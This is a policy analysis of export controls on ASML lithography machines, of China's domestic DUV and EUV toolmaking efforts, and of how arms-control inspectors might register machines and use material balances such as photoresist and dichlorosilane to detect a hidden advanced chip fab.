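Export rules on DUV machines vary by model and by country. The Netherlands has required licences for the NXT:2000i and more advanced machines since September 2023, which in practice stopped their sale to China. It extended the requirement to the NXT:1980i in September 2024, but still approves some exports. The United States bars Americans from servicing machines at advanced Chinese fabs, but its allies largely do not bar their own citizens from doing so.

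Restrictions on machine sales also depend on which fabs are blacklisted. Huali, a Shanghai chipmaker, is preparing a 7 nm line at a fab that was not on the American list when the House committee published its 2026 findings. The committee fears that such a fab could get all its machines before governments agree to restrict it. American officials cannot easily check on fabs, because visits need the Chinese government's permission, can take months to arrange and are escorted by security personnel.

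The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, is meant to replace this patchwork with countrywide controls. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching restrictions, extendable by up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If they refused, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. Those rules would almost certainly cover ASML's machines, because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for them in California.

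The bill is not yet law, but its chances have improved greatly. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to enter the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Negotiators have softened the part on servicing, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The Senate's original version also provided for licences, but with a policy of denying them, so how much the change helps ASML depends on how often the US government grants permission.

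Supporters of the bill argue that China has no adequate substitute for ASML's machines, so a ban would slow its production of AI chips, and that its existing capacity would decay without servicing. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has a lot to lose, because it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales are at risk, compared with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion it earns there from servicing. ASML could also face heavy penalties under new Chinese rules if it broke contracts to comply with American law.

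The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill altogether. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said so during a visit to Beijing in November, and trade minister Sjoerdsma has said that "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML is based. The European Commission also opposes the bill. Other critics point to the effect on ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

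Some analysts share Dassen's concern. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told CNA (*China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*) that Chinese efforts to build immersion machines would get "a huge shot in the arm" if ASML had to withdraw its engineers. Chinese fabs would have to adopt domestic machines, and Chinese toolmakers would learn from their use.

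Both sides are arguing about how many chips China can make in total. A sales ban could limit that total, but it would do little about a hidden line, because the few machines such a line needs are already in the country. A servicing ban might make the line harder to find, because ASML's engineers now visit many of the machines regularly and would notice if one had gone. Without these visits, an inspectorate would lose the best outside evidence of where the machines are.

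### Whether inspectors could register the fleet now

Inspectors could draw up a list of deliveries without entering China. ASML makes about 90% of the world's immersion machines and presumably has a serial number, delivery date and original delivery address for each one. Nikon could provide the same for most of the rest. The records should be best for the machines ASML delivered in 2024 and 2025, many of which it still services. A complete list of dry machines looks unrealistic because they are older, more numerous and more widely traded.

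The list of immersion machines would have to cover the whole world, because a machine that a Taiwanese or American fab sold years ago could be in China today. ASML sold 260 immersion machines in 2024 and 2025 alone, and there are probably well over a thousand worldwide. Tracing each one through its later owners would take much longer than checking 340 EUV machines, most of which are still with their first buyer.

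Finding the machines in China would require the Chinese government's cooperation. If three of the 343 were missing, inspectors who checked 184 at random would have a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was gone. Checking all of them would be better, and is feasible because they are at a few dozen sites. A fab might claim that a missing machine was scrapped years earlier, which would be hard to verify because there may be no proof either way for a machine dismantled before the agreement. Inspectors could ask to see the lens, which is large and very hard to make, but the owner might have sold it as a spare part.

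A retrospective register of immersion machines is therefore possible, and it might account for 95% or more of those in China. Even at 95%, about 17 of the 343 machines would be unaccounted for, several times as many as a hidden line needs. The register would be better at detecting machines diverted after an agreement begins, because their locations would already be recorded. It would also need a separate source for the immersion machines that China has begun to build, because neither ASML nor Nikon has records of them.

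## Chinese lithography and toolmaking

ASML's and Nikon's delivery records limit how many immersion machines a state could have hidden, but only while nobody else makes them. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started to. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters article, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Inspectors who want to know how many machines China has would then need more than a list of imports:

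machines in the country = imported + made at home − exported − destroyed

Five machines could be enough for a hidden line, although they are few compared with the 343 that China has imported from ASML. If a Chinese machine managed only 100 passes an hour, worked half the time and needed 50 passes per wafer, it would support 730 wafers per month. Three of them could then supply the hidden fab of 2,200 wafers per month, and the 20 machines planned for 2027 could supply six such fabs. Low speed would not stop a cheater, although poor alignment might.

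Trade controls would not catch these machines either. MIRI's draft agreement requires consent for transfers of chipmaking equipment between parties, but a machine moved from a Shanghai factory to a Shanghai fab does not cross a border.

### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, revealed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. They could not match the size of ASML's machine and made theirs many times larger to get more power, so it fills nearly a whole factory floor. At the time of the report, it had generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, and nobody appears to have reported one since.

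The builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. They also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, although Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble EUV and DUV parts. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a part gets a bonus. Salvage can supply enough parts for a prototype but hardly enough for a production line, because the supply of old machines is limited.

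The government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) describes the 2028 goal as the start of mass production, which is much harder than the goal Reuters reported. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that more than 3,000 researchers work on the programme and that the scanner maker SMEE integrates the system. Reuters mentions thousands of engineers coordinated by Huawei, but does not mention SMEE.

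One recruit to the project from ASML received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. He recognised former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Managers told staff that nobody outside could know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei kept its semiconductor teams apart from each other, and many employees slept on site during the working week.

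People broke the secrecy by talking to journalists, less than a year after the team finished the machine but about six years after the wider effort began. The programme had also left public traces. Policy documents offered foreign-based specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, a research institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and scientists filed patents. These showed that China was working on lithography, but not that there was a machine in Shenzhen. Huawei recruiters had also been approaching ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. An inspectorate could ask toolmakers to report such approaches, although European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees.

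China no longer hides its aim of developing EUV equipment. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that the work was under way, according to the Russian news report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He did not say when the equipment would be ready.

### Separate work on EUV light

Several other Chinese groups are working on the light source alone. The best known, led by ASML's former head of light source technology, Lin Nan, is at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. According to Asia Times, it fires a solid-state laser at a solid tin target. A solid target avoids the need to hit falling drops of tin, one of the hardest problems in ASML's design. Tom's Hardware reports that the team turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light and that a commercial source needs about 5.5%. Asia Times could not establish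 whether Lin has any connection with the Shenzhen prototype.

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, exhibited an EUV light source this autumn that it says produces more than 15 watts and runs for over 100 hours. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company did not switch it on at the exhibition. Langdao probably measures the light where the tin plasma emits it, whereas ASML measures it after a mirror has collected it. The source's specifications support this, because a 1,000-watt laser that converts just over 2% of its power to EUV light gives about 20 watts at the plasma. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, so the real gap is probably more than forty-fold.

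A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, electrical discharge. Shenzhen's EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million in November for a source with solid-state lasers, a collector made of many small mirrors, and wider nozzles that should clog less often, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese* describes the company's prototype as a benchtop unit. EUVIC says the prototype can already be used to inspect chips and develop photoresists, which need much less light than chip production.

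Researchers at Tsinghua University want to make EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference. The ring would be 32 to 48 metres across and could fit inside an ordinary factory building, but the project is still academic.

The amount of light an EUV machine needs depends on who is using it. A hidden fab starting 2,200 wafers a month with 14 EUV layers would need about 84 exposures an hour from a single machine running half the time. Four slow machines could do the same work at 21 exposures an hour each. But if each one filled a factory floor, the fab would lose much of the advantage of being small.

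### The domestic immersion scanner

Aishengna's scanner is closer to use, but there is little public evidence for it. The Information's report relied on two sources and Reuters's on one. The company has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work. Corporate records show that two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has since taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier.

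SMIC had begun testing a Yuliangsheng scanner by September 2025, according to the Financial Times, which compared the scanner to an ASML model from 2008. It was not expected to enter a production line before 2027. The Information expected the first Aishengna machines to reach SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT during 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered the first five. Any machines delivered were for testing. JPMorgan's analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines does not show that they can print thousands of wafers reliably.

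The scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. Nobody has published its alignment error, which largely determines whether multipatterning would work. Alignment error would be a problem on older Chinese machines, such as a scanner using 248 nm light for which SMEE won a government contract in December 2025. Its resolution of 110 nm would be enough to print the starting lines for 64 nm-pitch wires like those in TSMC's 16 nm process. But a cut through one of those wires has a margin of only 16 nm on each side, and the scanner's alignment error of 15 nm would use up nearly all of it.

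SMEE has machines in production. *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, relays the company's claim that its dry scanners have helped produce more than 10 million wafers and run over 92% of the time. If the figure counts passes through the scanners, only about eight scanners would be needed to reach it in a year, since one handling 150 wafers an hour and running 92% of the time would process 1.2 million.

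SMEE's record with immersion machines is worse. It announced one in 2023 but never deployed it, and state media deleted a claim that SMEE had succeeded. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, had yet to hear of mass production with a 193 nm scanner that China had claimed years earlier. Ahn thinks China publicises such machines partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless.

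### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese firms have done much better with other tools. Domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware. The share was over 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for measuring tools and 18% for lithography. Most of the lithography machines were for older chips and packaging.

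Naura, whose products include etching and deposition machines, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by 2025 sales. AMEC, an etching specialist, increased its revenue by more than 30% that year. SiCarrier showed about 30 tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, but tools shown there may be years from use in production. Industry executives told Nikkei that SMIC, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC had replaced foreign tools for etching, deposition, polishing and measurement with domestic ones.

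| Tool | Announcement | Trial in a fab | Production use | Evidence from outside the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Aim confirmed by Huawei; no machine shown | None reported | None | Anonymous insiders |
| EUV light source | Several groups | None reported | None | Patents and papers for some groups |
| Immersion DUV scanner | None by Aishengna | At SMIC since 2025 | None reported | Anonymous insiders |
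| Dry DUV scanner | SMEE | Yes | Yes, according to SMEE | A government contract |
| Etching and deposition | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier | Yes | Widespread | Sales figures and interviews with industry executives |
| Inspection and measurement | SiCarrier and others | Yes | Partial | Purchase figures and interviews with industry executives |

This uneven progress matters for a hidden fab because quadruple patterning shifts much of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. However, market share does not measure how well their machines perform the most difficult steps. In March 2026, the co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC and Naura described China's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

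Chinese fabs will have to adopt more domestic tools. Since the end of 2025, the government has required them to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese makers. American export controls also push them toward domestic tools. In Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Centre says that for Chinese customers "it may be this or nothing".

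### The hardest parts to replace

According to Reuters' sources, the Chinese EUV prototype lags behind ASML's machines mostly because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. CIOMP, an institute in Changchun, got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need considerable work.

Small defects in a mirror are costly. If each of the eleven reflections in an EUV machine kept 65% of the light instead of 70%, the wafer would receive less than half as much. The mirrors also have to be extraordinarily smooth. A common rule for a sharp image allows a total error of one-fourteenth of the wavelength, or about 1 nm for EUV. ASML's standard machine has six mirrors between the mask and the wafer, and a bump on a mirror shifts the reflected light by twice its height. If the errors are independent, each mirror can be off by only

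1 nm / (2 × √6) ≈ 0.2 nm

which is about the width of an atom. A real machine needs to do better still.

Immersion machines use glass lenses, which Zeiss makes for ASML and Nikon makes for itself. Institutes linked to CIOMP have developed lenses for Chinese scanners, but nobody outside the programme has published measurements of one.

**Light sources.** ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton make most of the lasers for DUV machines. RSLaser, a Beijing company, has developed an alternative. An EUV source would have to combine high power with clean mirrors and long running times, and no Chinese group has publicly shown one that does.

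A scanner's wafer stage has to move a wafer quickly and stop it within nanometres of the right place, thousands of times an hour. ASML designs its own stages. Beijing U-Precision, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, has developed stages for SMEE.

Tom's Hardware reports that Aishengna still imports many critical components from Japan and that late deliveries have limited it to about five machines this year. The delays make the 2027 target doubtful. Inspectors could use the Japanese exporters' records to estimate how many machines Aishengna could have built.

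### A few years or a few decades

UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but thinks an EUV machine is unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* is more pessimistic about immersion. It measures how long ASML and the wider industry took to get from one milestone to the next, then adds those periods to the dates of comparable milestones in China.

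| Goal | Chinese starting point | Time ASML or the industry took | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial 7 nm chips with immersion | SMEE founded, 2002 | 30 years | 2032 |
| | SMEE's first 248 nm machine, 2011 | 27 years | 2038 |
| | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8–11 years | 2033–2036 |
| Commercial 5 nm chips with EUV | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 23 years | 2038 |
| | Serious EUV work, 2021 | 23 years | 2044 |
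| | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 12–14 years | 2037–2039 |

The results depend heavily on which machines the forecasters treat as equivalent. They match the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. But ASML dates its first working prototype to 2001 and its first commercial chips to 2019, 18 years later. Counting the same 18 years from the Shenzhen prototype in 2025 would put commercial chips in 2043.

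China could develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did. It knows which designs worked, so it need not spend years trying to generate light from xenon, as ASML did before turning to tin. It can also hire ASML's former engineers, steal documents and dismantle machines it already owns. A state fund with about $48 billion lists lithography as a target, whereas ASML's suppliers had to convince themselves that EUV would be profitable. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. AI systems might also speed up the design work, although engineers would still have to run slow physical experiments.

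ASML had advantages that China lacks. Zeiss and Trumpf already led their fields, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML and tested its machines on real wafers. Chinese chipmakers have generally avoided domestic scanners when they could buy ASML's. ASML is also the only company that succeeded in developing EUV machines. Nikon and Canon tried and gave up, so a forecast based on ASML alone leaves out the possibility of failure.

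For an arms-control agreement, the larger problem is that these forecasts concern commercial production. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 to 2019, and a state that does not need to make a profit could use such machines. Early customers were exposing wafers with 11-watt sources in 2012. If the Shenzhen prototype resembles a machine from 2006 to 2008, progress at ASML's pace would bring Chinese EUV to the 2012 stage between 2029 and 2031. This fits the 2030 date from Reuters' sources and is compatible with the pessimistic forecast for commercial production.

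An 11-watt source is far too weak for the hidden fab. ASML reached 125 to 150 watts with machines it first shipped in 2017, and a machine with that much power might manage about the 84 exposures an hour the fab needs. On ASML's timetable, China would reach that power between 2034 and 2036. A domestic immersion scanner good enough for a small, wasteful 7 nm line could come several years earlier, perhaps before 2030, because SMIC already has a process to run on it and the scanner only needs to align well. Inspectors should therefore be more concerned at first about Aishengna's immersion scanner than about the EUV machine in Shenzhen.

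Domestic toolmakers also weaken a safeguard, which is that a hidden line using diverted ASML machines depends on ASML for spare parts. A company that can build its own scanner can probably make those parts too.

### Safeguards at the toolmakers

None of the draft agreements discussed so far sets out in detail how to inspect toolmakers, but nuclear inspectors have done something similar. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows, which are parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. This let it count the centrifuges Iran could build as well as those it was running. Iran stopped cooperating with this monitoring in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022. The IAEA has since said it cannot reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made in the meantime.

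A chip agreement could begin by requiring every company that assembles lithography machines or makes their critical parts to declare its sites, output and customers. The agreement should define these companies by what they do, because a list of names would soon be out of date. Aishengna did not exist before August 2023, and Naura has only recently started to develop lithography tools. The declarations should also cover prototypes, since a state could otherwise keep a working machine in a laboratory indefinitely and call it unfinished. One workable rule would be to register a machine as soon as engineers install its projection optics.

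Inspectors would then count finished machines at the factory, fingerprint each one and follow it to its fab. At 20 machines a year, they would handle about one every two and a half weeks. China might object that inspectors would learn its designs, but ASML would have the same objection to inspectors at Veldhoven. Both could more easily accept inspectors counting machines at the gate than touring the assembly hall.

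The count at the factory needs a check from component makers. For lenses, for example, the balance would be

lenses made = lenses in registered machines + lenses in stock + lenses destroyed

Suppose a lens maker has produced 24 lenses, and inspectors find 20 in machines and two in stock. Unless the company can show that it destroyed the other two, someone may have enough lenses for two hidden machines. Inspectors could do the same count for lasers and wafer stages, so a state would have to falsify several companies' records consistently to hide machines. Inspectors should also watch rejected lenses being destroyed, because a lens that SMIC would refuse might be good enough for a cheater.

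Japanese suppliers can provide some of these figures today. As Chinese firms replace the imported parts, inspectors will lose that independent check and have to rely on records and factories that the Chinese government controls. They would do best to start counting machines while Aishengna still makes only a few a year. If they start in 2030, they will have to reconstruct several years of production from the company's own records.

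A secret toolmaker would escape all of these counts. It would need its own supply of lenses, lasers and stages, or parts salvaged from old machines. Inspectors should therefore record every machine that an owner dismantles or sells for scrap. The toolmaker would also need specialists, who are harder to replace than floor space. The Shenzhen project gave its engineers false names to hide them, but its recruiters had to approach people who had worked for ASML, and some of those people talked about it.

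## Materials, consumables and other equipment as evidence

Besides machines, a hidden fab needs a constant supply of silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings (photoresist), gases and chemicals. For most of these materials, inspectors would not find a hidden fab by checking suppliers' order books, even though a few Japanese companies make many of them, because a fab producing 2,200 wafers per month uses too little to stand out in a country's total. The main exceptions are materials that only EUV machines use and, inside a declared plant, the amount of photoresist used per wafer.

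### Five conditions for a useful material

A material is good evidence of a hidden fab if few companies make it, because inspectors then have few sets of records to check. It should have little use outside advanced chips, or a buyer could easily explain an order. Each wafer should require a predictable amount of it, so that inspectors can calculate how much a declared fab ought to buy. It should spoil within months, so that an operator can't stockpile it before the agreement starts. The state should also have no domestic supplier, since it could order one not to disclose sales.

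**Silicon wafers** meet only the third condition well. Every fab buys them, Chinese companies make them, and they keep for years in sealed boxes. A two-year supply for the hidden fab, 53,000 wafers, would fit in about two shipping containers.

**Photoresist**, the light-sensitive coating, is better evidence. Each type of lithography machine needs its own kind. Immersion machines use "ArF" resist and older 248 nm machines use "KrF", both named after the gases in the lasers. Chinese makers met about 3% of the country's demand for KrF resist in 2025 and less than 1% for ArF, according to industry association figures in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*. Japan makes an estimated 50% to 80% of the world's resist. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reports that Shanghai Sinyang, which has worked on resists since about 2016, has sold only modest amounts of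 KrF resist for older processes. Most resists expire after six months to a year in cold storage. Their main weakness as evidence is that memory and legacy fabs use the same ones.

The number of **masks** a fab needs depends on the chip design and hardly at all on output. A 7 nm chip with 80 lithography steps needs about 80 masks, whether the fab makes a hundred wafers or many thousands. Each mask starts as a blank, a coated quartz plate about 15 cm square, so the whole set would fit in the boot of a car. If the hidden fab copied a declared design, a mask shop could write a second set. Setting up a secret mask shop would be harder because, according to McGuire, American and allied firms make all the advanced mask-making machines.

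EUV mask blanks are highly distinctive. They are layered mirrors like those inside an EUV machine, and two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all of them. An order from a company without a declared EUV machine would need a very good explanation. But a chip with 14 EUV layers needs only 14 EUV masks plus spares, so a cheater could buy all the blanks in one small order.

**Etching and cleaning gases** are poor evidence. Solar and display factories use some of them in large amounts, and Chinese companies produce them at scale. Other countries partly depend on China for tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that fabs use to deposit metal, because China mines most of the world's tungsten. *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes supply constraints after Chinese export curbs.

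**Packaging film** is a narrower chokepoint. Nearly every high-end processor package contains an insulating film called ABF, and the Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes over 95% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. China supplies less than 5% of the ABF it needs. The hidden fab would make dies for about 26,000 accelerators a month. If each accelerator sat on a base 8 cm square with 14 layers of film, the fab's monthly output would require about 2,400 square metres of ABF, or 0.12% of what Ajinomoto makes in a month.

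A Chinese substitute may soon undermine even this evidence. Huazheng New Material's film has reportedly passed reliability tests in Huawei's Ascend systems. The company's first production line can make 3 million square metres a year, so the hidden fab would need about 1% of that.

**Inspection and etching machines** last for years, so inspectors would have to track their locations, as with lithography machines. McGuire estimates that American and allied firms hold 100% of the market for inspection and measuring tools. This must be an overstatement, since Chinese fabs already buy a quarter of their measuring tools from domestic suppliers, though it may hold for the most advanced tools. An operator could also use fewer inspection machines and accept a lower yield.

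| Input | Main suppliers | Chinese substitutes | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | In production | Weak |
| ArF photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka, Shin-Etsu | Under 1% of demand | Moderate, best when compared with wafer starts |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka, Shin-Etsu | None known in production | Strong, but only for EUV fabs |
| DUV mask blanks | Hoya, Shin-Etsu | Mostly for older chips | Weak, because a fab needs so few |
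| EUV mask blanks | Hoya, AGC | None known in production | Strong if found, but easy to hide |
| Etching and cleaning gases | Kanto Denka, Resonac, Linde | Widespread | Very weak |
| Dichlorosilane (deposition gas) | Shin-Etsu, Denal Silane | Output equal to 31% of demand in 2024 | Weak |
| ABF packaging film | Ajinomoto | Under 5% of demand | Moderate, but declining |
| Inspection tools | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech | About 25% of purchases for measuring tools | Moderate |
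| Etching machines | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Over 40% of purchases, with deposition machines | Weak |

### Telling advanced production from legacy production

EUV materials clearly distinguish advanced chipmaking from legacy chipmaking, because nobody makes legacy chips with EUV. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one from an immersion machine, so a given dose contains far fewer photons and the resist has to use them more efficiently. A few Japanese companies dominate the market for advanced resists, according to UBS's *APAC Chemicals*.

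An agreement should not define EUV resist as a liquid. SemiAnalysis describes a process from the American toolmaker Lam Research that deposits a metal-based resist from vapour. A fab using it would buy a deposition machine and its chemicals, and those purchases might never appear in a traditional resist maker's records.

A 7 nm line without EUV uses the same kinds of resist and gas as a 28 nm line, only more of them, so the types of material don't distinguish it. Quadruple patterning adds two film depositions and about four etches to each layer, besides the exposures that cut the lines. For a chip with ten such layers, that means an extra 20 depositions and about 40 etches per wafer. TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment ‘Budgets’ of Chipmaking* notes that EUV saves chemicals by eliminating patterning steps.

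The extra work would still be hard to see in national purchase data. A 14 nm film of silicon oxide covering a 300 mm wafer weighs about 2 milligrams. The extra etching at 2,200 wafers per month would occupy about three machines, if each handled 50 wafers an hour and ran 80% of the time. Memory makers use the same patterning methods, so an unusual order for deposition chemicals could come from one of them. Purchases of KrF resist don't distinguish advanced chip production from mature production either. Semiconductor Digest reports that fabs use it both for mature chips and for the larger features of advanced ones.

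Inside one plant, a rise in the ratio of resist to wafers can indicate a hidden production line. Suppose a declared legacy fab starts 50,000 wafers a month and gives each one ten immersion exposures. A hidden line starting 2,200 wafers a month, with 50 exposures each, would raise the plant's wafer use by 4% but its immersion resist use by 22%. Ordinary changes in demand would normally change both by similar proportions. This is probably the best sign of an upgraded legacy plant that purchase records can provide, although a manager could attribute the rise to a new product with more layers, which inspectors would then have to examine.

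### A mass balance for one gas

Fabs use dichlorosilane gas to deposit thin films of silicon and its compounds. China publishes unusually detailed figures for it because of a trade dispute. In September 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce issued a preliminary ruling that Japanese companies were selling the gas too cheaply. Importers must now pay deposits of up to 99.2%, AP reports.

Chipmakers do not generally publish how much of the gas each wafer takes, but an average gives a rough idea. The industry association SEMI forecast that China would have capacity for 8.85 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month in 2024, which is about 3.9 million of the larger 300 mm wafers. Dividing the ministry's figure for national demand by a year of that capacity gives a little under 10 grams per wafer. At 10 grams, the hidden fab would use

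2,200 × 12 × 10 g ≈ 264 kg a year

| Dichlorosilane in China, 2024 | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Imports from Japan | 292,750 |
| Chinese production | 140,221 |
| Difference between these and demand | 13,029 |
| Total demand | 446,000 |
| Hidden fab at average use per wafer | 264 |
| Hidden fab at ten times average use | 2,640 |

The hidden fab would account for about 0.06% of national demand, or 0.6% if its process used ten times as much of the gas as the average process. Imports from other countries and changes in stocks probably explain most of the 13,029 kg difference, which is about 50 times what the hidden fab would use. The difference was 49,331 kg in 2022 and 5,761 kg in 2023, so it varies far too much to reveal a small user. The ministry's demand figure for 2024 also appears to be rounded to the nearest thousand kilograms, and the resulting error of up to 500 kg could be enough to hide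 the fab.

As a liquid, 264 kg of dichlorosilane would roughly fill an oil drum, and it would cost about $8,000 at the 2024 price of 223 yuan per kilogram. A Chinese supplier could easily provide that amount. The ranges in the ministry's ruling imply that the largest domestic producer, Tangshan Sanfu, ran at no more than about a quarter of its capacity in 2024, and its unsold stock had grown two and a half times in two years.

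Photoresist gives a somewhat better result. Its use depends on the number of exposures, so the hidden fab's share of China's immersion resist should be close to its share of the country's immersion exposures. At 50 exposures per wafer, the fab would need 110,000 exposures a month. If the 343 machines that China has imported from ASML each made 165 exposures an hour and ran 80% of the time, they would make about 33 million a month. The hidden fab's share would be 0.3%, or 0.7% if half the machines were idle.

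Assuming that each coating takes 2 millilitres, the hidden fab would need 220 litres of immersion resist a month, or about 60 one-gallon bottles. Its share of immersion resist use would be at least five times its share of dichlorosilane at average use, but still too small to stand out. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan expects China's resist market to grow by 13.4% a year, Báo Mới reports. If use of immersion resist grew that fast, nine days of ordinary growth would add as much as the hidden fab.

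### What purchase records have revealed

Customs data are of limited help. Dichlorosilane shares a customs code with other products, so the ministry could not tell from China's own customs statistics how much was imported. It judged the exporters' figures incomplete and relied on an industry research firm's numbers, which Tangshan Sanfu had supplied. Those numbers are not neutral, because Tangshan Sanfu was the company asking for protection. Foreign analysts who have only published trade statistics would find it even harder to spot a hidden fab's purchases.

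The same ruling shows that a supplier can lose track of its product. One Japanese exporter, Sumitomo Seika, buys all its dichlorosilane from other companies, then repackages and resells it. Another, Air Liquide Japan, sent all its exports through an affiliate in China, which repackaged and resold the gas but did not submit its own answers to the ministry. Shin-Etsu and Air Liquide claimed that their gas went into advanced chips but admitted that they did not know what their customers produced. Inspectors who audited only the Japanese exporters would therefore identify distributors but not always fabs.

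Company filings and sales records help track large flows of equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign toolmakers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Five Chinese companies already under American restrictions were among those firms' top customers between 2022 and 2024. But totals for a country or a large customer don't show which building a machine went to, and the suppliers to Huali's planned 7 nm line remained unidentified.

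Export-control cases show how buyers use other companies to hide their purchases. Huawei, for example, obtained Ascend dies from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as if they were its own product. Researchers identified one inside a Huawei processor in October 2024, which was possible because a die carries evidence of who made it. Photoresist leaves no comparable trace because the fab strips it off the wafer long before the chip is finished.

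American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with exporting restricted AI chips through a company called ALX Solutions. The committee describes at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, although the stated end users were elsewhere. Inspectors could look for the same mismatch between payer and stated end user when a little-known distributor orders resist or gas. This mismatch would be a weaker clue inside China, where the same government could control the distributor, the bank and the hidden fab.

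### How stockpiles blur the figures

Purchases equal consumption only if stocks stay the same. An inspector has to calculate

material used = material bought + stock at the start − stock at the end

and an error in either stock goes straight into the answer. If inspectors misjudged China's stock of immersion resist by one week's supply, they would be wrong by about 2% of annual use, six times what the hidden fab needs.

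Stockpiling is a poor sign of cheating because Chinese fabs have good reasons to hold large stocks. Japan began requiring a separate licence for each export of ArF and EUV resist a year ago and extended the review period from 30 to 90 days, according to Báo Mới. A fab that may wait three months for a permit has good reason to keep several months' supply. Chinese companies have also stockpiled machines, and the House committee notes that China has been the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment for four years in a row.

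An operator who planned ahead could buy wafers, masks and most gases years before an agreement took effect. Photoresist is harder to store because it expires. A hidden fab running for two years would need fresh resist at least once, and probably several times. It could use expired resist but would risk more defects. An agreement could therefore limit how much resist each plant may hold and have inspectors check expiry dates, although operators would object that a small stock left them exposed to a foreign embargo.

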